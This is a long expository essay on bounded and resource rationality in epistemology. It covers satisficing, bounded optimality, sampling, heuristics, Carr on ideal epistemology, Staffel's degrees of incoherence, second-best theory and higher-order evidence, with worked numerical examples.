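Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, began this work in the 1950s, when economists usually assumed that people compare all their options and choose the best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted to replace this assumption with an account of behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. His project became known as bounded rationality. Icard (2023) points out in *Resource Rationality* that the name now covers two projects. Some psychologists use it for studying how far people fall short of the usual standards, while others use it for a standard that takes people's limits into account.

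Simon's best-known proposal is satisficing, which means setting a level that would be good enough and taking the first option that reaches it. Suppose Ben is looking for a flat. He would give flats scores from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and each viewing costs him the equivalent of 2 points. If the best flat so far scores *x*, one more viewing will improve on it by an average of

(100 − *x*)²/200 points.

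This is more than 2 points only while *x* is below 80, so he should take the first flat that scores at least 80. If each viewing deducted 8 points, he should take the first that scores at least 60. Andrew Caplin and his colleagues proved a more general result of this kind. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) use it to argue that satisficing can be the best strategy when gathering information takes time or effort.

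Simon himself did not think that people find the best strategy, and he denied that bounded rationality was about optimisation. Ben's case shows why. He can work out that 80 is the right level only if he knows how flats vary and how much effort a viewing takes, and learning that takes effort too.

### The cost of thinking and the regress

In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. A person with type I rationality chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A person with type II rationality also counts the effort of deliberating as a loss of utility. In chess, for example, a type II player with three minutes for a move would choose which positions to examine so as to find the best move she can in that time.

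The difficulty is that she has to work out which positions those are:

1. She wants to choose a move, and examining positions takes time.
2. To use the time well, she must first decide which positions to examine.
3. That decision also takes time, so she must decide how long to spend on it.
4. The decision about how long to spend takes time as well, and so on.

All these decisions use the same three minutes. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, add that deciding what to examine is often harder than choosing the move. Good suggested a fairly simple way for a chess program to decide what to examine, but his method was far from optimal. Such a rough method can't be justified if every decision has to be the best possible after counting all the time spent deciding.

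Russell and Subramanian look for the best program for a limited reasoner, without requiring each of the program's decisions to be the best possible. Many philosophers concluded instead that limited reasoners should give up optimising. A chess program might contain the rule "never spend more than three minutes on a move". The rule is justified if programs with it do better over many games than programs without it, and the program does not have to justify it during a game.

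### Bounded optimality

Their definition has four ingredients. *M* is a machine, and *L* is the set of all programs it can run. **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability *p*(*E*). Finally, a utility function *U* assigns a value to everything that happens when a program runs in an environment. The value of a program *l* is then its average result:

*V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) = the sum of *p*(*E*) × *U*(what happens when *l* runs on *M* in *E*) over all environments *E* in **E**.

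A program is bounded optimal for *M* and **E** if no other program in *L* has a higher value.

A perfectly rational agent must be the best of all possible functions from observations to actions, including those that no machine could carry out in time. Bounded optimality compares only programs that the machine can run, so some program always meets the standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2^26 bits, so it can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs. That number has about 20 million digits, but it is finite, so at least one of the programs must be the best at chess, although this argument doesn't show how to find it.

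The definition is about actions, but it also covers beliefs if the actions are answers to questions and *U* measures the accuracy of those answers. It could then be used to compare epistemic rules by the accuracy of the beliefs they produce on a given brain or computer.

### Reading addresses before the next letter

Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for a simple machine that sorts mail. The machine has several procedures for reading an address, and the slower ones are more accurate. It can run them one after another, and when time runs out, it uses the answer from the most accurate one that has finished.

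Suppose there are only two procedures. The quick one takes 1 second and is right 40 per cent of the time, while the careful one takes 5 seconds and is right 80 per cent of the time. A correct reading is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. The best program depends on the timing:

| Time available | Best program | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 seconds | quick only | 0.40 |
| Always 6 seconds | careful only | 0.80 |
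| Unlimited, but each second costs 0.05 | careful only | 0.55 |
| Anything from 0 to 10 seconds, equally likely | quick, then careful | 0.52 |

In the last case, the quick procedure alone would be worth 0.36 and the careful one alone 0.40. Running both is better because the machine has an answer after 1 second and a better one after 6. Russell and Subramanian prove that a single procedure is always enough when the deadline is known or when an answer loses a fixed amount of value per second. When the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in order of increasing accuracy can be better, and they give an algorithm that finds the best sequence.

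They also simulated a sorter with 40 procedures. At the best speed, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single procedure on the same hardware.

These programs require the probability of each deadline. A more general program can do without it on a faster machine. It runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on. Suppose another program has found an answer after *t* seconds. The general program will run a procedure whose deadline is at least *t* but less than 2*t*, and all its runs up to and including that one take less than 4*t* seconds in total. On a machine four times as fast, it will therefore have an answer at least as good by the same time. It still needs a signal that time is up, or a level of accuracy at which to stop.

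The regress partly remains, because someone has to find the program. But a designer can do this in advance, so the effort is spread over many decisions. People have no designer, so their good rules would have to come from evolution or learning. Icard mentions work by Patricia Rich and others, who argue that if finding the best program is intractable, evolution can't reliably find it either. People's rules could still be good, but they aren't guaranteed to be optimal.

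### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have adapted bounded optimality to study how people think. Icard writes the basic idea as

value of a program = how well it does the task − what it costs to run.

Lieder and Griffiths turned this into a research procedure called resource-rational analysis:

1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Suggest which methods the mind could use to approximate that solution, what they cost, and how much accuracy is worth.
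3. Find the method with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they differ, correct the assumptions about the problem or the mind and repeat the procedure. Stop once the assumptions are realistic enough.

Nobody in the experiment has to carry out step 3. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved most of these problems, so people can use the resulting rules. They acknowledge that these processes have limited information, so the rules people end up with may not be the best.

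### How many samples to take

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked how many possibilities a person should imagine before choosing. Suppose Anna plays a game with many rounds. In each round she chooses between two options, one of which has a 0.7 probability of being right, given her evidence. She cannot calculate which option is more probable, but she can imagine possible outcomes. Each imagined outcome, or sample, has a 0.7 probability of favouring the more probable option.

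If she takes one sample and follows it, she picks the more probable option 70 per cent of the time. Her chance of being right is therefore

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

With three samples, the majority matches the more probable option with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Her chance of being right is therefore 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3, or about 61 per cent. If she calculated exactly, it would be 70 per cent. The first sample raises her chance of being right by 8 percentage points over a random guess, and the next two together add only about 3 more.

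Suppose she wins a dollar for each right choice and loses nothing for a wrong one. Making a choice takes 10 seconds, in addition to any time she spends on sampling. Her average winnings in 1,000 seconds depend on how long a sample takes:

| Samples per choice | Chance of being right | 5 seconds per sample | 1 second per sample | 0.1 seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | **$50.00** | $50.00 | $50.00 |
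| 1 | 58% | $38.67 | **$52.73** | $57.43 |
| 3 | 61% | $24.54 | $47.20 | $59.57 |
| 5 | 63% | $18.14 | $42.32 | $60.45 |
| 7 | 65% | $14.44 | $38.21 | **$60.71** |

She should guess at random when samples are slow, take one sample when they are faster, and take seven when they are very fast; nine would be slightly too many.

Guessing is the best strategy only because mistakes carry no penalty. If Anna lost a dollar for each wrong choice, random guesses would earn her nothing on average, so she should always take at least one sample. Vul and his colleagues calculated the best number of samples for someone who does not know how strongly the evidence favours either option. With equal gains and losses, one sample is best whenever a choice takes less than about ten times as long as a sample. Flexible strategies, such as stopping once one option is far enough ahead, need about the same number on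 average.

People seem to answer some questions this way. In one study that Vul and his colleagues discuss, participants predicted the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. Their median answer was close to the Bayesian one, but individual answers varied about as much as the possible baking times, as if each person had imagined only one or a few cakes. Some of the variation that looks like noise could therefore come from a rule that saves effort.

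The argument assumes that people can draw samples in the right proportions. When the evidence is complicated, drawing even a few samples can take a very long time. The conclusion also depends on having many similar choices to make. For a single important decision, Anna may have no better use for her time, in which case she should keep thinking for longer.

### Fast modules with reasoning in charge

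In Pollock's account of the mind, reasoning oversees quick but inflexible modules. This is another design for a reasoner with limited time. *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* explains that modules are fast partly because they can run in parallel, while reasoning has to proceed one step at a time. Reasoning handles situations that no module covers, and otherwise intervenes only when there is an explicit reason to doubt a module's output.

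This arrangement avoids most of the regress, because a person does not have to decide each time whether to think further. Suppose her modules produce 1,000 beliefs in a day, 50 of them false, and checking each belief takes 10 seconds, so that checking them all would take nearly three hours. If 60 of the beliefs come with a warning sign, such as strange lighting, and 40 of those are false, she can remove most of her errors in ten minutes by checking only those 60.

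Pollock thinks that modules are neither rational nor irrational, because people cannot observe how they work. He thinks we can criticize only how reasoning supervises them. Bounded optimality instead evaluates the whole program, so a module that jumps to conclusions could be a good or bad part of it whether or not the person can observe the module. Both views can be right about different things. If David has no reason to suspect that a module biases him towards his daughter's piano playing, it would be unfair to blame him for it, but he would judge pianists better without it.

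### Heuristics that suit an environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has studied heuristics that use only a small part of the available information. One is take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person first considers the most reliable cue, such as whether either is a national capital. If exactly one is, she chooses it and stops. If not, she goes on to the next cue, perhaps whether either has a major football team.

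Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every cue a weight and adds them up. They used 20 sets of real data, on subjects such as city populations and school drop-out rates. Each method learned from half of the data and then made predictions about the other half:

| | Cues used on average | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
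|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did better than take-the-best on the data it had already seen but worse on new data, because it overfitted. With many weights to adjust and few examples, regression fits some of the weights to chance patterns that do not recur. Take-the-best has less to learn, so these patterns affect it less. Simsek and Buckmann (2015) found in *Learning From Small Samples* that people or machines could largely learn simple heuristics of this kind from only a few examples.

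Psychologists call results like these less-is-more effects. In the sampling example, Anna accepted some loss of accuracy to save time, but here the simple rule is more accurate and also takes less effort. The comparison does not show that ignoring information is better in general. With enough data, regression would estimate its weights well, and statistical methods that guard against overfitting could do better than both regression and the simple rule.

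How well a heuristic works also depends on the environment. Take-the-best works well if one cue is much more informative than the rest, but it can fail if many equally good cues point the other way. Simon compared human rationality to a pair of scissors, with the mind's limits as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. Gigerenzer, who calls his approach ecological rationality, therefore studies where a heuristic works rather than whether it is rational in general. People can use his findings to choose a heuristic only if they can tell what kind of environment they are in.

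### Avoiding clutter

Limited memory affects which conclusions are worth drawing. If Ben believes that the party is on Friday, it follows that the party is on Friday or the moon is made of cheese. Any other claim could replace the one about the moon, so a single belief has endless consequences of this kind. Even without new claims, someone with 20 beliefs could join them with "and" in more than a million ways. Harman's principle of clutter avoidance is that people should not fill their minds with such trivialities.

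Harman's principle is a condition on good rules for changing beliefs. It does not tell people to examine each consequence and reject the trivial ones, since that would take as much effort as believing them. One rule that meets the condition is to draw a conclusion only when one has some interest in whether it is true. Boghossian's Modus Ponens already allows this, since it permits beliefs without requiring them.

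Clutter avoidance also explains why people forget their reasons. OSCAR stores every inference it makes, and a person who did the same would soon have more records than beliefs. Harman thinks people may keep a belief after forgetting how they got it, unless they learn that their reasons were bad. This saves memory but makes some mistakes hard to correct. If Anna has forgotten that a belief came from a particular newspaper article, she will not give up the belief when the newspaper retracts the article.

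Ben cannot use the principle as an excuse, because he plans to go to both evenings and so it matters whether they clash. But in other cases a person cannot tell whether a consequence matters until she has drawn it, so anyone who follows a rule for avoiding clutter will sometimes miss something important.

### Whether costs can excuse anything

If researchers can freely assume how burdensome a reasoner finds each mental task, they can seemingly make any behaviour look optimal, so calling a behaviour optimal doesn't explain it. Suppose Anna takes seven samples when each takes a second. A researcher could say that she enjoys imagining things, so sampling is almost no burden to her. He could also defend Vic's counter-induction by claiming that Vic would find learning another rule unbearably tiring.

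Icard replies that the costs have to be consistent. A researcher measures some resource, such as time or energy, and converts it into lost value at a single rate for all the programs he compares. He may estimate the rate from people's behaviour, but he cannot choose a different rate for each program. This makes it possible to test the theory:

1. In Anna's game with free mistakes, she takes one sample when a choice takes 10 seconds. If this is the best number for her, a sample must take her between about 0.3 and 1.6 seconds.
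2. Now let each choice take 100 seconds. With samples of that length, she should take at least five.
3. If she still takes only one, either her rule is not the best one or the assumptions about her are wrong.

Some predictions have failed. Lieder and Griffiths report studies in which participants judged, for example, whether more dots were moving to the left or to the right, and could earn more by deciding faster. People gathered more evidence before answering than the best strategy required. Researchers could remove the mismatch by assuming that people dislike mistakes, but they would need separate evidence of this dislike.

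Another safeguard is to work out the best method before looking at what people do. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes a program that derives the best heuristics for a given decision environment, including choices between gambles. Researchers still decide which mental operations the program may use and the penalty for using each one.

The reply therefore succeeds only for careful studies. In step 5 of resource-rational analysis, researchers can revise their assumptions after a failure, and each revision makes a good fit less impressive until they test it on new data. Lieder and Griffiths present their approach as a way of finding hypotheses about the mind, not as a new standard for judging people. Even a perfect fit shows only that a method is good for some goal, given the time and effort it takes. That goal could be accuracy or peace of mind, and the method is a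 good way to form beliefs only if the goal is accuracy.

### Rational inquiry and rational belief

Philosophers disagree about whether a theory of justified belief should account for people's limited abilities and the effort of thinking. Thorstad argues in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* that it should. Everyone accepts that a person need not lift a five-ton boulder, and that it can be foolish to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train. Thorstad thinks that, likewise, nobody has to carry out a calculation that is beyond them, and that some calculations people can do are not worth the effort.

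Jennifer Carr has objected that standards for limited reasoners are likely to be mere conventions. On Sinan Dogramaci's theory, for instance, people call beliefs rational or irrational to get everyone to use the same rules, so that they can trust each other's reports. Several sets of rules might serve this purpose equally well, so choosing between them could be as arbitrary as choosing which side of the road to drive on.

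Thorstad answers that this is a feature of Dogramaci's theory, not of bounded rationality. One could instead hold that people should think in whatever way makes their own beliefs most accurate. The right rules would then vary with ability, and someone who can easily think for longer might have to do so, even if her neighbours do not. This seems right, although two programs can still be equally good. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, running a middling procedure alone has the same value as running a quicker one first. But such a tie depends on the machine and its task, not on any agreement between people.

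A harder question is whether rational inquiry makes the resulting belief rational. Thorstad distinguishes the indirect view, which he attributes to Simon and on which it does, from the direct view, on which a person's inquiry and her belief each need their own evaluation. Suppose Anna takes one sample, as she should, and comes to believe that the less probable option is right. Her belief is rational on the indirect view, but on the direct view it may still go against her evidence, even though only a wasteful amount of thinking would have prevented it. Thorstad adopts the direct view, the more modest of the two.

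The two views also differ about Ben. Checking the dates would take him a minute, and missing an evening he has promised to attend would upset his friends, so he ought to check. On the indirect view, his belief that he can go to both events is irrational because he avoided an inquiry that was clearly worth the effort. On the direct view, he can be criticised for not checking, but his belief may still be justified in the meantime, and by Pollock's definition it is.

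## What the ideal requires of those who cannot meet it

Ben could check two dates in a minute, but no amount of checking would make all his credences coherent or make him certain of every logical truth. Ideal epistemology, the study of how a reasoner without human limits would form beliefs, includes rules that require both. Nonideal epistemology studies rules that most people can follow most of the time. Philosophers who work on the ideal rules usually think these rules apply to everyone and that actual people break them. Critics doubt that the ideal rules matter, and sympathisers disagree about whether people who cannot meet the ideal should get as close to it as they can.

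### One ranking with different limits

Carr, in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, answers three challenges:

- Ideal epistemology changes the subject. By ordinary standards many people are rational, but by ideal standards nobody is, so "rational" seems to have a different meaning there.
- It demands the impossible. "Ought" is supposed to imply "can", and nobody can follow the ideal rules.
- It is pointless. If everyone always breaks the rules, they do not distinguish a careful judge of evidence from a conspiracy theorist.

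Carr's answers rely on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's theory of "ought". On this theory, a claim about what someone ought to do depends on a ranking of possibilities and on the circumstances that the speaker treats as fixed. The person ought to do whatever she does in all the best possibilities that those circumstances leave open. In Carr's example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both claims are true, although she cannot do both. Both rank possibilities by the library's rules, but only the claim about tomorrow treats her lateness as fixed.

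Claims about belief can differ in the same way. A person ought never to lose evidence, but if she has forgotten some, her credences ought to fit the evidence she remembers. Carr thinks that ideal and nonideal epistemologists rank belief states in the same order and disagree only about which mental limits to treat as fixed. If she is right, they are discussing the same subject.

Whether a person can do something also depends on what the speaker treats as fixed. Anna cannot play the violin today, but she can in the sense that nothing about her hands would stop her from learning. Ideal epistemologists treat no mental limits as fixed, so their "ought" implies only a very weak "can". In everyday life, people don't excuse every inability either. People with a delusion called somatoparaphrenia believe that one of their limbs belongs to someone else, and they keep believing it when they see proof.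 Most people would still call this belief irrational.

The ideal ranking can include rules for people who fall short, just as library rules cover people who are already late, so it need not be pointless for them. Nora's prior made her confident in her roulette hunches, so conditionalizing only keeps her confident. In Carr's deliberately simple list of back-up rules, someone with an unreasonable prior should break conditionalization and adopt the credences that a reasonable prior would have given her. If she cannot remember all her evidence, she should use what she remembers.

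Even if inability is no excuse, Carr argues, internalists can deny that the ideal requires people to believe every truth, because a person's own mind does not determine what is true elsewhere. The requirement is also a problem in itself, because some truths cannot be correctly believed together. Suppose it is snowing in Oslo and Anna is unsure whether it is. She could not correctly believe both of these truths, because believing that it is snowing would end her uncertainty.

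### Fictional Lagrange

Carr also claims that only the top of the ranking is free of convention. A convention, in her sense, is a regularity that helps people coordinate, though a different one would have worked equally well. Her main example uses Joseph-Louis Lagrange's theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares (for instance, 15 = 9 + 4 + 1 + 1). A fictional Lagrange believes the basic principles of arithmetic and infers the theorem from them in a single step, without a proof. His inference is valid, but most people would call it a lucky guess.

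Dogramaci (2015), in *Communist Conventions for Deductive Reasoning*, has a simpler example, known as Peirce's Law:

((*P* → *Q*) → *P*) → *P*,

where the arrow means "if … then". A truth table of four lines shows that it is always true. So does a table of the same size for "if *P* and *Q*, then *P*". Yet a student who accepts the simpler statement at sight seems rational, while one who accepts Peirce's Law at sight does not. People count very few of the infinitely many valid rules as rational ways to form a belief, and truth alone does not explain their choice.

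In *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations*, Dogramaci (2012) presents a theory he calls epistemic communism, according to which calling beliefs rational or irrational gets people to share rules. Since nobody could learn or check every valid rule, a community has to settle on a small set. Many sets would be about equally small and powerful, so the choice among them is a convention. Dogramaci allows that evolution may have made part of this choice.

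Carr accepts this account of ordinary standards and adds that a reasoner without limits would not need to choose among valid rules and could use them all, including Fictional Lagrange's. Ordinary standards are therefore sometimes stricter than the ideal, forbidding an inference that the ideal permits.

The example does not establish that the prohibition is a convention. People may distrust Fictional Lagrange because someone who leaps to theorems usually gets many of them wrong. If he had announced a hundred difficult theorems and mathematicians had later proved them all, they would trust the next one much more, as Hardy did with Ramanujan. But his record would then be evidence for the theorem, and the original question was whether his leap could justify it without such evidence. Dogramaci's theory gives a possible answer, though minds like Fictional Lagrange's are so rare that people's intuitions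 about him are hard to trust.

Carr thinks that standards for induction involve conventions too. One person might need to see 23 quokkas with black noses before she is 80 per cent confident that all quokkas have them, while another needs only 19. Each standard looks best to the person who holds it, but both would benefit from sharing one. This is a difficulty for Carr because unlimited computing power would not settle which number is right. She acknowledges that some of what objective Bayesians regard as ideal may be conventional. Her claim about the top of the ranking is therefore more convincing for deduction than for the choice of priors.

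### Limits that excuse and limits that do not

Carr also thinks that no natural boundary separates the limits that excuse people from those that do not. The piano teacher David cannot remember every note his pupils play, and nobody would call him irrational for that. He also cannot easily stop favouring his daughter, but people do count this bias against him. The universality of memory limits does not explain the difference, since many biases are nearly as common. The possibility of improvement does not explain it either, since people can train their memories as well as reduce their biases. Most people expect others to see that "it is snowing and windy" implies "it is snowing", but not to see Lagrange's theorem at once. Many cases lie between these two, with no obvious cut-off.

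Ordinary judgments of belief also ignore many differences between individuals. A billionaire may have a moral duty to give away a sum that no one else is obliged to give, but people rarely make special allowances for the beliefs of those who are unusually prone to conspiracy theories. Carr explains this by the need for shared standards, which would be hard to maintain if everyone first had to study everyone else's psychology. People do sometimes make such allowances, as when they call a belief rational "given" someone's inflated view of his driving. Carr takes this as evidence that which limits count can also depend on the conversation.

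A vague boundary does not make every judgment arbitrary. Some people are clearly bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates them from others. Carr's examples support her claim that nonideal standards are partly conventional, but they leave room for clear cases, such as Vic's trust in counter-induction. Thorstad proposes that people should think in whatever way makes their own beliefs most accurate, which would also avoid many of the conventions.

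Critics may ask why the ideal matters if most useful comparisons are between options that fall short of it. Amartya Sen made a similar point about justice, using the analogy that we can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing which is the highest in the world. Carr replies that the ideal shows what is fundamentally good in belief. If people had better memories, they would do well to adopt stricter conventions about forgetting. If all their limits disappeared, the ideal rules would serve the aim of truth better than any others, at least where truth alone can settle which rules are best.

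Carr does not think that nonideal epistemology is less important than ideal epistemology. Nonideal epistemology has to combine the ideal with psychology, to learn people's limits, and with the study of the conventions people use, so that it can propose better ones. *Epistemology Idealized* (2013) describes an older, more modest ideal. Over the centuries, philosophers mostly tried to describe the best that human beings might hope to achieve, and then how people fall short of it. That ideal already accounts for some human limits, so someone who wants advice may find it more useful than a description of a mind that knows every theorem.

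### Measuring the distance to coherence

Julia Staffel has tried to make the unreachable ideal useful by measuring how far people are from it. *Settling the Unsettled* explains that her book *Unsettled Thoughts* defends the claims that rationality comes in degrees and that nonideal thinkers should try to approximate the ideal. Suppose Anna and Ben both know that a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads. Anna's credence in heads is 0.49 and Ben's is 0.1. Both break the rule that credences should match known chances, but Anna's squared distance from the right credence is 0.0001 and Ben's is 0.16.

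We can measure how far a person's credences are from coherence by their distance to the nearest set of credences that obeys the probability axioms. Anna's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain are each 0.1 above the nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, so the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Another measure is her sure loss to a Dutch book of one-dollar bets, which is 20 cents.

The table shows what happens if she changes her credences. The error columns give the squared error (the Brier score), and the last column applies if the real chance of rain is 0.6.

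| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Sure loss | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | $0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | $0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | none | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | none | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

The improvement in the first three rows is an example of a general result that Glauber De Bona and Staffel proved in 2017. For the Brier score and similar measures, an incoherent person who moves her credences straight towards the nearest coherent set becomes more accurate whatever happens, even if she moves only part of the way. This matters for people who could never become fully coherent, because the original argument from accuracy implies only that full coherence is free of a certain fault. One way of reducing incoherence both improves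 accuracy and makes a person less vulnerable to sure losses.

A person's distance from coherence is also the largest improvement in accuracy that she could guarantee herself. Anna's error is now 0.52, and she could be certain of reducing it to 0.50, so her distance is 0.02. Someone who passes up a guaranteed $90 seems to make a worse mistake than someone who passes up a guaranteed $1. If the same is true of accuracy, a larger distance from coherence is a larger fault.

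The more coherent of two people does not necessarily have better beliefs. Suppose Ben has credences of 0.1 in rain and 0.9 in no rain. His credences are fully coherent, but if it rains, his error is 1.62 and Anna's is 0.52. De Bona and Staffel's result applies to moves along the direct path from a person's credences to the nearest coherent set, and Ben's credences are not on Anna's path.

Sure losses are an even less reliable guide to how well someone will decide. Nora's credences about roulette are coherent, so no bookmaker can guarantee that she loses, but her credences still lead her to bet all her money on a hunch. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues that the size of a possible sure loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. It proposes measuring their practical value with scoring rules like those used for accuracy. If the practical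 and epistemic measures are similar enough, an incoherent person can move towards coherence in a way that guarantees more of both kinds of value.

Another difficulty is that a person's degree of incoherence can depend on luck. Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.1 that it will snow tomorrow, 0.06 that it will snow and the bus will be late, and 0.06 that it will snow and the bus will be on time. The last two should add up to 0.1, but they add up to 0.12. Her credences for a late bus without snow and an on-time bus without snow are 0.45 each, which correctly add up to 0.9.

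- If it snows and she divides by 0.1, as conditionalization requires, her credences in a late bus and a punctual one become 0.6 each. A mismatch of 0.02 has become 0.2.
- If it does not snow and she divides by 0.9, they become 0.5 each, and the mismatch has disappeared.

The same person, using the same method, can thus become much less coherent or perfectly coherent, depending on the weather. The philosopher Boris Babic objects that comparisons between incoherent people are therefore too sensitive to luck. One could reasonably reply that the measure evaluates a belief state and not the person who holds it, but that makes the measure less useful for deciding who reasons better.

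Fictional Lagrange is a problem for distance measures too. If he becomes certain of the theorem, he is closer to the ideal than someone who gives it a credence of 0.5, so his certainty is an improvement by Staffel's standard. By ordinary standards, it is worse than a credence of 0.5. Carr considers the proposals compatible because she describes the standards people use, whereas Staffel can be read as proposing standards they ought to adopt.

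### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

The last two rows of the table show why it matters how Anna becomes coherent. If the chance of rain is 0.6, her credences should be 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. Suppose she is anxious about a drought and cannot lower her credence in no rain. She could still make her credences add up to 1 by cutting her credence in rain to 0.4. This would remove the sure loss, but she would do better to remain incoherent, because changing the one credence that was right would raise her expected error from 0.52 to 0.56.

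If she could change both credences but did not know the chance, moving to 0.5 and 0.5 would be a safe improvement. Even then, if the chance was in fact 0.6, the expected error of her credence in rain would rise from 0.24 to 0.25, while that of the other credence would fall from 0.28 to 0.25. De Bona and Staffel guarantee an improvement only in the total error.

Economists have studied a related problem since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their theory of the second best. If the best possible outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot hold, it may be better to break some of the others as well. This can happen when the benefit of meeting one condition depends on meeting others. For example, if the best treatment for an illness combines two drugs and one is unavailable, taking the other alone may do nothing or even harm the patient.

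Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, points out that "approximating an ideal" can have several meanings. Suppose an ideal party has 100 guests and cake for 100. If nobody comes, it would be silly to make all that cake, but it would still be right to follow the ideal ratio of one piece per guest and make none. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem shows that following even ideal relations of this kind can be a mistake. It applies when someone wants to make the best of at least three adjustable quantities under some restriction, and cannot choose the best value of each separately.

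Daoust applies it to credences in three propositions: *A*, *B* and "not *B*". The ideal requires the credences in *B* and "not *B*" to add up to 1, and the credences in *A* and *B* to multiply to 0.5, the known chance that both are true. He then supposes that the person can hold only some combinations of credences, perhaps because of a bias. She can still meet the ideal, with credences of about 0.77, 0.65 and 0.35. A further restriction makes this impossible. The closest she can get is about 0.89, 0.70 and 0.24, which breaks another mathematical condition that the ideal state met.

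Daoust assumes throughout that the person in his example should minimise her distance from the ideal requirements. The example is therefore compatible with Staffel's advice to get closer to the ideal, as judged by a good measure of distance. It counts only against keeping every feature of the ideal that one still can. Daoust chose the restrictions to fit the theorem, so the example shows that such cases are possible, but not that people often face them.

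His other example, the organisation of science, is easier to recognise in practice. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community may do best if some of its members pursue the less promising theory. Suppose ten scientists who all use method X would solve a problem with probability 0.6. Five using X would solve it with probability 0.5, and five using Y with probability 0.4. If the methods succeed independently, splitting the group gives

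0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

Daoust considers three things a community needs: different methods, trust in each other's reports, and mutual criticism. Criticism finds more errors when people use different methods, but they also find it harder to rely on each other's conclusions. If a community could not afford a second method, more money for criticism might therefore achieve less than the ideal suggests. Daoust doesn't give exact formulas for these effects, so his argument is only a plausible sketch.

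The effort coherence takes is another reason not to pursue it above all else. Thorstad notes in *Accuracy and Coherence* that people learn well and often have accurate beliefs, although they are not especially coherent. A limited reasoner has to balance coherence against accuracy. The Bayesian sampler, for example, trades some coherence for accuracy. Someone who spends time making its estimates add up might do better to imagine a few more cases instead.

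### Doubt about one's own reasoning

Limited reasoners also get evidence about how well they are reasoning. Philosophers call it higher-order evidence, and a common example is a pilot short of oxygen. She calculates from her fuel gauge and the wind that she can reach a distant airport. Then she learns that at her altitude the air may contain too little oxygen for clear thinking, and that people in this condition usually feel perfectly normal. In fact she has made no mistake.

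The warning contains no information about fuel or wind, so it does not change how strongly the figures support the pilot's conclusion. It resembles the study about biased parents that Mary, who was unbiased, read. The philosopher David Christensen thinks the pilot should still become less confident. She cannot dismiss the warning by pointing to her own calculation, because the warning is about whether she can trust such calculations. Christensen accepts that she then fails to give her figures the weight they deserve. In his view, ideals of rationality can conflict, so a person with evidence of her own fallibility may have to violate one whatever she does.

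A simple calculation shows what lowering her confidence could involve. Suppose the pilot's figures give a probability of 0.95 that she has enough fuel. She knows that in her condition such results are sound 80 per cent of the time, and that otherwise they are worthless, which leaves a probability of 0.5. Her adjusted credence should be

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

The difference could affect what she does. If running out of fuel would be ten times as bad as landing early at a nearer airport, she should fly on only if her credence is above 0.9. She would fly on if she used the original result, but land if she used the adjusted one.

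Maria Lasonen-Aarnio denies that such warnings always remove a person's justification. If the pilot reasoned correctly from good evidence, her belief may remain justified, and may even remain knowledge, when she ignores the warning. But Lasonen-Aarnio distinguishes being unreasonable from having an unjustified belief, and she calls the pilot unreasonable because ignoring such warnings is a bad habit that would lead her to make mistakes when her reasoning really is impaired.

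The squared errors help to locate the disagreement. They are for a single credence, and assume that the pilot's probabilities are right:

| | Expected error if she keeps 0.95 | Expected error if she adjusts to 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| When her calculation is sound | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| When it is worthless | 0.453 | 0.380 |
| Overall | 0.129 | 0.120 |

Adjusting is the better policy for someone who cannot tell whether her calculation is sound. On this day, however, the pilot's calculation was sound, and 0.95 was the better credence. Lasonen-Aarnio can agree that the policy is good and still evaluate the belief by the evidence about fuel. Christensen's view seems the better account of what the pilot should believe when she has to decide, since by then she knows about the warning.

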